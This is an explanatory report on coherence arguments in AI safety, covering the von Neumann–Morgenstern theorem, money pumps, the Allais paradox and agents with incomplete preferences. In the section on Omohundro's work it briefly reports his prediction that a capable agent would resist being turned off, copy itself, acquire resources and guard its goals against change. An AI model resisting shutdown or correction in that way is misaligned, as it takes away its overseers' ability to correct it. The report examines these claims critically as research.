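# Do coherence theorems imply that capable agents behave as expected utility maximisers, and when would it show?

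## What is an expected utility maximiser, and what does a coherence argument claim?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s, and much of microeconomics is based on it. An expected utility maximiser assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Since 2007, several researchers who study AI risk have argued that capable AI systems will come to choose this way whatever their designers intended, because any other pattern of choice exposes an agent to avoidable losses. This is a coherence argument, and if it is sound, people can predict something about how AI systems will behave before anyone builds them.

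### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Here, an agent prefers A to B if it would take A when it has to choose between them. Most real choices are between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery in this sense, because it might rain.

The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3, which makes it look like a good bet. But suppose the £4 is the gambler's bus fare home. She might put the utility of winning £10 at 5, the utility of losing her fare at −8, and the utility of leaving things as they are at 0. The expected utility of the bet is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.5, and she should turn it down. In general, if $L(\omega)$ is the probability of outcome $\omega$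 in lottery $L$, and $u(\omega)$ is the utility of that outcome, then

$$EU(L) = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

An outcome can be the state of the world at one moment or a trajectory, meaning a whole history of states and actions. The expected utility formula is the same for both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the probabilities were known, as they are for a roulette wheel. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann in 1963, extended the theory to cases like a horse race, where the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief.

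### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why should anyone's preferences fit this formula? Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that four conditions on preferences are enough. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact modern statement. The conditions, or axioms, are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
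- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers B to the gamble when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when $EU(L) \geq EU(M)$. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. The function is unique up to a change of scale and zero point. Replacing $u$ with $au + b$, where $a$ is positive, describes the same agent, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

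The usual proof constructs utilities from the agent's preferences. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ that makes the agent indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance $p$ of the best outcome and $1 - p$ of the worst. By independence, the agent is also indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with every outcome replaced by its matching gamble. After this replacement, every lottery reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome is the original lottery's expected utility.

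### Calculating, or acting as if

The theorem does not address what happens inside the agent, so "expected utility maximiser" can mean two different things. One is a system that explicitly calculates expected utilities. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) described such a system in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*. The system lists its possible actions and uses its beliefs to work out the likely consequences of each. It then computes the expected utility of every action, takes the one with the highest, observes what happens, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem.

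The phrase can also mean only that an outsider could describe the agent's choices as if it did all this. Bales adopts this weaker meaning, arguing that the agent's inner workings make no difference to prediction. That is fair if the description covers every choice the agent would make, but a description fitted to past choices might not hold for others.

The rest of this report uses the weaker meaning, illustrated here by an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the explanatory website Arbital. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million to spend. Among many other things, he could buy a liver transplant that saves one child for $1 million, or a dialysis machine that saves three people for $100,000. He cares only about saving as many lives as he can, and he would think it shameful to put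 a price on one. So he reshuffles the spending until he cannot see how to save anybody else. An observer will nonetheless find that he has bought everything that costs less than, say, $500,000 per life and refused everything that costs more than $600,000. Any price between those two figures fits his behaviour, even if he never thought of one. If no single price fitted, he could have saved more people with the same money (leaving aside options too large to fit the remaining budget).

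### Three taxi rides

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. It does not show that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off. To predict anything about capable agents, we need a reason to think that it does, and the standard illustration is circular preferences.

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives an example with taxis. An agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, so it pays $50 for a ride there. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, so it pays another $50 to go to San Jose. But it also prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so it pays a third $50 to return to Berkeley. The agent has spent $150 and is back where it began, and since it still prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, it may well set off again.

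No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and Berkeley a higher number than San Jose, which would put Berkeley above itself. The round trip is also a dominated strategy, meaning that an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If the agent had stayed at home, it would have been in the same city with $150 more. A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

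Besides circular preferences, the argument assumes that the agent cares about money, or about something money buys, and that it is willing to pay for what it prefers. An agent that accepted free trades but never paid for one could cycle through its options without losing money. Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study, that preferring one thing to another means preferring it by some margin, so there must be some price, perhaps a tiny one, that the agent would pay.

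The taxi example also doesn't show how the agent should rank the three cities, since the agent could escape the money pump by adopting any of the six consistent rankings.

Expected utility is mostly about chance, which cycles don't involve, so Yudkowsky's essay turns to the Allais paradox. Most people who are offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million take the certain million. In another group, offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. Anyone who would make both choices violates independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a coin lands heads. No utility function fits both choices. If nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility $x$, the first choice requires $1 > 0.9x$, but the second requires $0.45x > 0.5$, or $0.9x > 1$.

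The essay then shows how the violation loses the agent money. If a coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent plays for the prize selected by a switch, either the million or the gamble on five million. The switch starts at the million. Before the flip, the agent prefers the gamble, so it pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin then lands tails, the agent prefers the certain million and pays a second penny to move the switch back. The agent therefore loses one penny on heads and two on tails.

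Incoherent beliefs can also lead to a guaranteed loss. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will value a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They will trade a whole apple for it and get back only 0.8 apples, whichever way the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

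### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

Money pumps are much older than worries about AI. Gustafsson opens with a story set in 1955, in which a dean extracts $60 from a professor by offering him three contracts in a cycle, and asks whether the professor's preferences are irrational. Using such stories to forecast how machines would behave was new in 2007.

In a September 2007 talk, Omohundro (2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*) noted that von Neumann and his successors had started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. It is hard to argue that an AI which evolved in some complicated way must accept them, so he made the stronger argument that violating them wastes resources. He called the violations "vulnerabilities", places where a system uses up space, time, matter or energy with no benefit by its own standards. In his example, a traveller with circular preferences wastes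 time and fuel driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to find and remove such vulnerabilities. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that self-improvement makes systems converge on the architecture of von Neumann's economic agent.

"The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2008) brought the idea into AI safety. It warned that a chess-playing robot, unless its builders designed it very carefully, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources. When Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, he illustrated circular preferences with Memphis, New York and Chicago. In that talk he also went well beyond the as-if reading, arguing that such systems would need to represent their utility function explicitly and guard it against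 change (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). The representation theorem does not support this claim. He argued for it separately, on the grounds that a system which keeps modifying itself needs a clear record of its goals if its later versions are to serve them.

Yudkowsky (2016) took up the argument in a Stanford lecture, *AI Alignment*, whose slides include a part headed "Coherent decisions imply a utility function". His essay for Arbital followed a year later and credits Omohundro with the circle of cities. The essay's argument is broader than Omohundro's because it does not depend on self-modification and the loss can be of anything the agent values, including lives and fruit. Yudkowsky holds that a large family of coherence theorems all point towards expected utility and that no rival theory has comparable backing. However, he concedes in a footnote that the essay's examples are intuitive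 arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs.

### The argument in steps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion, and Bales adds a further premise about whether the conclusion is of any use. Put together, they give:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
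3. So sufficiently capable agents will satisfy the axioms, and one can describe them as maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing this tells us something useful about what they will do.

Strictly speaking, a coherence theorem would prove that agents who violate certain axioms are liable to lose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not prove this, though people easily mistake it for one that does. Omohundro told his Stanford audience that the theorem basically shows that an agent which does not behave as a maximiser is open to losing resources for nothing. Showing that violations expose an agent to loss requires a separate argument for each of the theorem's four axioms, and philosophers dispute whether anyone has supplied these arguments.

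The prediction that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies is a separate, empirical claim about designers, training and competition. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early review of Omohundro's work, objected that even if every non-maximiser is exploitable, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. A money pump shows that an agent would lose in some possible series of trades, but the agent loses nothing if nobody offers those trades. The conclusion therefore requires capable agents to avoid possible losses as well as the ones they actually meet. Omohundro recognised this difficulty and argued that markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, whereas a self-improving system would look for all of its weaknesses.

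Bales points out that the argument is complete without a claim about usefulness, but that an abstract model of a system has little point if it yields no predictions. One such prediction is that the chess robot will resist being turned off, which does not follow from the existence of some utility function alone.

### At what stage?

Even if every step of the argument eventually holds, it is unclear when. Nearly every version uses a word like "sufficiently", which its proponents have mostly left vague. For Omohundro, the rational economic agent is the limit of a process that removes irrationalities one at a time, and a system removes one only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Arbital accepts that perfect coherence requires more computation than any finite agent has, and expects only that humans will be unable to predict a large lapse in advance. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments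 imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes a still weaker claim, that there is some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee that advanced systems become coherent. Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. In practice, one could hope to meet only a bounded maximiser, an agent that approximates expected utility maximisation as well as its limited time and computing power allow.

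An asymptotic result concerns what holds in the limit and guarantees nothing about any given stage, so we may learn very little from it about a particular machine. One example, which Omohundro mentions, is Marcus Hutter's 2002 proof that a single algorithm can solve any well-defined problem within a factor of five of the fastest possible program. The guarantee applies once the problem is big enough, and Omohundro adds that the result is not directly practical. A finite-time result would instead bound the error or the loss after a stated number of steps or amount of computation.

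We also have no reason to expect all of an agent's inconsistencies to disappear together. It might give up the taxi circuit after one lap because it would notice losing $150, but go on making Allais's choices for years because they cost it two pennies at most, and only when someone has built the switch.

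## Do the theorems show that an agent which is not a maximiser must lose something?

The question of when an agent sheds its inconsistencies matters only if they leave it worse off. The first premise of the coherence argument is that they do, because an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. People who defend this premise usually cite a family of "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* and concluded that none of them states or implies the premise.

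To meet his standard, a theorem only had to show that every agent which is not a maximiser would follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation, even if that situation were very unlikely.

### What each theorem proves

| Result | What it assumes | What it proves | Any mention of loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities, and preferences that satisfy the four axioms | Some utility function fits the preferences | No |
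| Savage | Axioms on preferences, with no probabilities given | Some utility function and some set of probabilities together fit the preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A different set of axioms on preferences | A representation of the same general kind | No |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | Some set of bets guarantees a loss if and only if the beliefs break the rules of probability | Yes, but only through beliefs |
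| Cox | Axioms on degrees of belief | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities | No |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | Yes |

The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey results are all representation theorems, and none of them implies that an agent which breaks the axioms ends up worse off. Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's derives the agent's probabilities from its choices. For example, if an agent would rather win $100 on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, it must think rain more likely than heads.

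The Dutch book theorems do concern loss. They apply to people like the bettor who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. A companion result shows that an agent is open to a guaranteed loss if it updates its beliefs by any rule except conditionalisation. An agent conditionalises when it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned on the supposition that the new evidence was true. Both results, like Cox's theorem, constrain only what the agent believes, so a passenger could have flawless probabilities about the traffic and still pay for taxi rides in a circle.

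The complete class theorem comes closest to the result that the argument requires. It is about policies, which are rules for choosing actions based on observations. Suppose a walker can take an umbrella, a raincoat or nothing. The umbrella is worth 6 to her in rain and 4 in dry weather, the raincoat is worth 2 and 5, and going without is worth 0 and 10. Neither alternative beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to decide between them does, since it is worth 3 on average in rain and 7 in dry weather. There is also no probability of rain that makes the raincoat her best choice, because it beats the umbrella only if the chance of rain is below 20% and beats going without only if the chance is above about 71%. The theorem shows that the policies which are not best under any probabilities are also the ones that some other policy, possibly a randomised one, beats in all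 circumstances.

However, the theorem assumes that the walker already has a utility for every outcome. Judging the coin toss by its average also treats her as an expected utility maximiser for coin tosses. The theorem derives only her probability of rain. Thornley objects that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it has no bearing on an agent that lacks them.

### Omohundro's derivation

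Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI tries to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from axioms. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley identifies it as the probable origin of the claim that an agent which is not a maximiser must lose something, and finds two errors in it. Omohundro ignores completeness, so he treats the absence of circular preferences as transitivity and any transitive set of preferences as a full ranking. He also ignores continuity. Omohundro's argument about gambles is a simplified version of one Green published in 1987, but Green assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claimed to give only qualified support for independence.

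An agent's strict preferences can be free of circles and still not fit any utility function. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent within each pair. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. No utility function fits these preferences, because her indifferences would require all three amounts to have the same utility. Yet her strict preferences don't form a circle, so nobody can lead her round one as in the taxi example. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, makes the general point that the classic money pump works only against circles of strict preference and so doesn't fully defend transitivity.

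Gustafsson uses lottery tickets to show how the coffee drinker can be exploited. A draw has three possible results. One ticket gives her one, two or three lumps, depending on the result. Another gives two, three or one, and a third gives three, one or two. She should prefer the one-two-three ticket to the two-three-one ticket, since she can't taste the difference on the first two results and does better on the last. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the two-three-one ticket to the three-one-two ticket, and the three-one-two ticket to the one-two-three ticket. Her preferences are then cyclic, so the exploiter can profit by trading with her. The argument also assumes that she prefers a ticket that is never worse and sometimes better.

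### Two cents on the Allais paradox

Money-pump arguments all concern loss, but their conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about the agent.

Arbital's version of the Allais pump replaces the coin with two ten-sided dice. One gives the tens digit and the other the units digit of a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, the agent wins $1 million if the number is 90 or above, a 10% chance. With the switch at B, it wins $5 million if the number is 91 or above, a 9% chance. As before, the agent pays one cent to move the switch from A to B. If the tens die then shows a 9, A now guarantees $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays a second cent to move the switch back.

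The agent loses one cent nine times in ten and two cents otherwise, compared with leaving the switch alone. The average loss, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 cents, is small compared with the millions at stake, but the agent is sure to lose at least one cent.

### Foresight

An agent that knew about the second offer in advance would leave the switch at A and keep both cents. It would see that it was going to move the switch back whenever the switch mattered, so paying the first cent would gain it nothing. Reasoning like this, from the last choice back to the first, is called backward induction.

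It also protects people with circular preferences. Suppose a professor prefers a full professorship to an associate one, an associate one to a better-paid assistant one, and the assistant one to the full one. He holds the full professorship, and his dean offers to swap it for the assistant post, then that for the associate post, and finally, for a fee, to swap the associate post for the full professorship again. The professor can see that he would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would mean paying to get back the full professorship. He would rather stay an assistant professor, so he accepts the first swap, turns down the second and pays nothing.

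The exploiter has to change the offers to catch an agent who looks ahead and refuses the first trade. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, describes a design by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in which a trader called Mr Whippee repeats any offer that his customer refuses. Refusing the first trade no longer lets the customer keep what she has, because she might accept the same trade later, and backward induction leads her to accept all three trades. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that this design requires the agent to trust its own future rationality even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally, where it would have some reason to expect another mistake.

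Their solution is to use problems in which the choice that backward induction recommends always ends the series. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains one of this kind, the Upfront Money Pump, which we can put in the dean's mouth. The dean opens by offering to leave the professor alone for $20. If he declines, the dean will offer him the associate post in exchange for the full professorship, and if he declines that, the assistant post. There are no other offers. The professor reasons backwards:

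1. He would accept the assistant post, since he prefers it to the full professorship.
2. So declining the associate post would lead to the assistant post. He prefers the associate post, and would accept it.
3. So declining to pay $20 would lead to the associate post. He prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, and he pays.

He could have kept the same job without paying anything by refusing all three offers. If small changes in money don't alter his preferences, a longer chain of offers can raise the payment above $1 million.

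The same book repairs the Allais pump so that it works on an agent with foresight, which escapes the two-cent version. The agent already holds a 9% chance of $5 million, and the exploiter asks for one cent to go away. If the agent refuses and the tens die shows a 9, he will offer to exchange its gamble, by then a 90% chance of $5 million, for a certain $1 million at no charge. The agent knows it would accept, so refusing to pay would turn its gamble into a 10% chance of $1 million, which it likes less. If the difference is worth more than a cent to the agent, it pays to prevent its own later choice and ends up with its original gamble minus one cent.

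Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend the method to people who dislike unknown odds. Take a fair coin and a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather have a ticket that pays $100 on heads than one that pays $100 on red, and would also prefer a ticket on tails to one on black. Suppose such a person is about to learn whether the two results match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, a ticket on heads is worth the same as one on red, and a ticket on tails the same as one on black. If they don't match, heads wins when black does and tails wins when red does.

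If she would like red at least as much as heads after a mismatch, then whatever she learns, she will no longer prefer heads to red, although she does now. If she would instead prefer heads to red after a mismatch, she must also prefer black to tails, since these are then the same two bets. So whatever she learns, she will no longer prefer tails to black, although she does now. Either way, she can foresee giving up a preference she holds today, and Elga and Gustafsson show that this makes her vulnerable to a money pump. Their proof avoids the strong kind of backward induction and makes few assumptions about how she handles unknown odds, but it still assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive.

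### What the pumps assume

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson lists his assumptions after each argument. He assumes that the agent knows every offer in advance and keeps the same preferences throughout. At each point, it considers only the options still available, not those it has passed up, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. He also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, and that preferences which would force an agent to do so in even one possible situation, however unlikely, are irrational in every situation.

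The last assumption makes sense in a theory of rationality, where luck should not decide whether someone is rational, but it is much less helpful for forecasting. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. Someone predicting the behaviour of AI systems needs to know how likely those effects are.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for continuity and for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs all assume completeness. Thornley infers that if the case for completeness fails, money pumps have established none of the other axioms either. That is right about the full axioms, but the Upfront Money Pump and the one-cent Allais pump do not rely on completeness, so there is still an argument against strict cycles and against outright reversals like Allais's. Avoiding both is not enough to make an agent an expected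 utility maximiser.

Critics also complain that money pumps prove too much. In one example, an agent receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to its money, but if it accepts every one, it must hand everything back and pay a penalty. An agent that simply prefers more money to less seems bound to accept each offer, and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that an agent using backward induction would see where accepting everything leads, and so could not be rationally required to do it, but he only sketches what the agent should do instead. The difficulty arises only with infinitely many offers, and Bales sets such cases aside as irrelevant to modelling AI.

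### Keeping to a plan

The agent might instead make a plan and stick to it. The professor could decide at the outset to refuse every offer and then do so, even when he is offered the assistant post he would otherwise have taken. He keeps his job and his $20. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and it avoids the loss in every pump described so far.

Gustafsson replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* by asking what sticking to the plan involves when the tempting offer arrives. If the professor still prefers the assistant post and turns it down anyway, he is choosing against his own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If adopting the plan changed his preferences, he escaped by giving up the circular ones, which the argument was meant to show he should do. If the plan makes him unable to accept, he had a way to bind himself that the original case did not include, and the exploiter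 could design a case in which using it would not be worthwhile. Gustafsson also rejects the defence that the professor cares about keeping to plans or about not being a money pump. By the time the dean offers the assistant post, Gustafsson argues, the reasons for the plan have lapsed, and honouring it for its own sake is like honouring a sunk cost.

A more mildly resolute agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This policy would not help the professor, who prefers to depart, but it matters for agents that lack a preference between some options. Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences relies on a policy of this kind.

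Gustafsson's case is strong as a criticism of human reasoning, but it has a gap as a forecast about machines. According to the coherence argument, capable systems will not follow dominated strategies. A system that reliably refuses the dean's offers doesn't follow one, even if a philosopher would call the refusal irrational. If the system avoids the loss by rewriting its preferences, it becomes coherent, as predicted. But it might instead be built or trained to keep to its plans. Its one-off choices could then remain cyclic, and it would lose nothing in the cases it had planned for.

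Keeping to plans has drawbacks. The system must know roughly what offers are coming and remember what it decided. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* suggested that anyone defending such policies should count the memory the policies use and ask whether it could do more good elsewhere. The simplest safe plan is never to trade, but it gives up every trade worth making.

### Continuity and the fixed penny

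For continuity, even Gustafsson claims only a near money pump. His example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

In Bales's example, someone like this holds a gamble that will almost certainly give her two candy bars but carries some risk of death. She prefers one certain bar to the gamble, and prefers two certain bars minus a penny to one certain bar. So she will pay a penny to swap the gamble for two certain bars. She will pay it whether the risk of death is 10% or 0.01%, and the benefit shrinks towards nothing as the risk falls. But there is always some benefit, so she never suffers a sure loss. Bales concludes that the premise as usually stated is false, or at least that nobody has given adequate grounds for it.

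Bales doubts that we can simply assume capable AI systems will avoid this near-exploitation too. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed sum to reduce any chance of it. The AI would still not be easy to exploit. If a stranger promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether some other use of the £100 had a better chance of producing infinite value.

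He thinks two other repairs are more promising. One is to use a formal model without continuity, though it might constrain behaviour too little to predict much. The other is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. This may make very little difference in practice, since any finite record of choices between such gambles would also fit an agent that assigned an enormous but finite value to avoiding death.

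### A label, or a missing theorem?

Many replies to *There are no coherence theorems* were about its title. Commenters objected that the theorems obviously exist and have something to do with coherence. One compared the title to saying there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem (a proof that no ranked voting system can satisfy a short list of fairness conditions) might not hold in practice. Another proposed a looser definition, under which a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property.

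Thornley accepts that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would count as a coherence theorem under the looser definition. But he argues that the coherence argument needs a premise about loss, and renaming the theorems does not supply one. He is clearly right, so the dispute about the label does not need to be settled here.

A more substantial reply was that hardly anyone believes the strong claim. One commenter said it is easy to imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that his objection was that some agents which are not maximisers need never follow a dominated strategy at all, rather than that exploiters are rare. His examples are agents with incomplete preferences. Bales disagrees about these agents, and suspects that the money pump against them succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI would behave.

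The alignment researcher John Wentworth defends the theorems but concedes that they have limits. He considers it debatable whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a coherence theorem at all. In his view, the theorems that matter assume that the agent wants more of some resource, such as money or energy, and infer its other preferences from how it uses that resource. An agent that could have reached the same position with less of the resource, whatever happened, is then not a maximiser. Wentworth also lists cases that the theorems do not cover. An idealised financial market wastes nothing, but in general no single utility function describes it. A bookmaker with a private source of information changes his odds for no reason that outsiders can see.

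Wentworth thinks the real case for expected utility is that many different theorems, along with some empirical results, point in roughly the same direction. He takes this as a sign of a better theorem that nobody has found yet. Yudkowsky makes a similar appeal in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he writes that all roads lead to Rome.

Agreement between theorems is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and complete class theorems all assume complete preferences, so their agreement is no evidence that a capable agent's preferences will be complete. The missing theorem might not help the coherence argument either, because Wentworth expects it to show that an efficient system is equivalent to a market of expected utility maximisers, and such a market need not behave like a single maximiser.

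## Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid loss and still not be a maximiser?

None of the results so far shows that an agent needs complete preferences, so completeness needs its own argument. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without ever losing anything it values, the coherence argument fails at its first premise, because no utility function describes such an agent.

### Gaps and ties

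An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley tells these apart by sweetening one option, which means making it slightly better. An indifferent agent will then prefer the sweetened option. For example, most people have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, but will want whichever pot gets an extra dollar. An agent with a preferential gap can still lack a preference after the sweetening. The owner of a long-lost wedding album might have no preference between the album and a Fabergé egg, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar.

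No utility function fits these preferences, just as none fits the coffee drinker's preferences about sugar. It would have to assign the album the same number as the egg and the same number as the egg with a dollar, but the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

An agent's choices need not reveal a full ranking, even if it always has to choose something. A person who picks arbitrarily between the egg and the album might be indifferent or might have a gap in her preferences, and one choice isn't enough to distinguish the two. We have to see what she does when the offers change. Even then, the evidence can be hard to interpret. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that checking whether a set of observed choices fits some incomplete preference is computationally hard when the observer can't choose which options to offer. Van Hees,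 Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact conditions under which sweetening tests reveal incompleteness, and conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

### A pump that permits a loss

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps. Suppose our agent holds the egg and knows that two offers are coming. It can first swap the egg for the album. If it does, it can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it might accept both swaps. It would then have paid a dollar for an egg it already owned.

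The professor with circular preferences was in a worse position, because refusing to pay would have gone against his preferences. Here the agent's preferences allow it to make both swaps and lose, but it could refuse either swap without acting against any preference.

Thornley proposes a policy that removes even the chance of a loss. The agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it will not accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album.

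Thornley argues that this policy can never make the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can use backward induction.

1. An agent with foresight would not have gone on if it liked both B and C less than A. So it likes at least one of them no less than A.
2. Suppose it likes B less than A. The policy then rules out B, and the agent has to take C.
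3. This would override a preference only if the agent liked C less than B.
4. But then, by transitivity, it would also like C less than A. Both options would be worse than A, which contradicts the first step.

The same reasoning extends to longer series of offers, so the policy blocks every money pump for completeness.

The argument that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid loss depends heavily on the assumption that the agent knows its future offers. Thornley defends this assumption by saying that if an agent loses out through ignorance, nothing is wrong with its preferences. That seems right, but a forecaster wants to know whether the agent will lose, whatever the cause. In a later comment, Thornley said he had become less convinced that the assumption is reasonable when predicting what advanced systems will do.

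Gustafsson nonetheless claims in *Money-Pump Arguments* to have a compelling case for completeness. The case relies on an extra principle of caution, roughly that an agent should avoid situations where it might choose something worse and has nothing to gain. An agent that can count on itself to follow its policy has little reason to be so cautious. Gustafsson also rejects policies that depend on options the agent has already passed up. But Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences.

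Still, Bales's suspicion that the pump works as a prediction of behaviour has some merit. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each offer would lose its dollar a quarter of the time, and would have about a 94% chance of losing at least once in ten such pumps. Its builder would want to fix this, but could do so either by filling the gap in the agent's preferences or by adding Thornley's policy, and the pump gives no reason to expect one fix over the other.

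### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns the idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent discards any available plan that it likes less than another available plan, along with any that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. From the rest, it picks any plan that was not strictly worse than another at an earlier point. The rule uses the past only to break ties, so it never requires the agent to choose a plan it disprefers.

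Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. The egg pump is a problem only for opportunism, because the agent's preferences allow the loss but don't compel it.

The theorems require only that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference, which is weaker than full transitivity. The coffee drinker fails this condition. When outcomes are certain, an agent that meets it is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead. If it also follows Petersen's rule and looks ahead, it is opportunistic. This remains true when outcomes are uncertain, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent uses the rule with backward induction, the result holds without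 that proviso.

Petersen also proves that backward induction without the extra tie-breaking condition does not guarantee opportunism, so an agent with gaps has to take account of what it could have had. But the positive results show that an agent that knows its decision problem can have gaps, avoid every sure loss, and have no utility function.

### A committee that makes deals

John Wentworth once held a similar view for different reasons. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) describes an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. It never trades one for the other, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades. It behaves like a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and either can veto any change. Wentworth argues that such committees can represent any preferences without cycles if the number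 of options is finite.

He was mainly interested in systems whose choices depend on their history. The traders in a financial market are utility maximisers, but what the market as a whole will buy depends on how wealth is distributed among them, which depends on earlier trades. The traders won't spontaneously give their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between two distributions of wealth and tends to keep the one it has.

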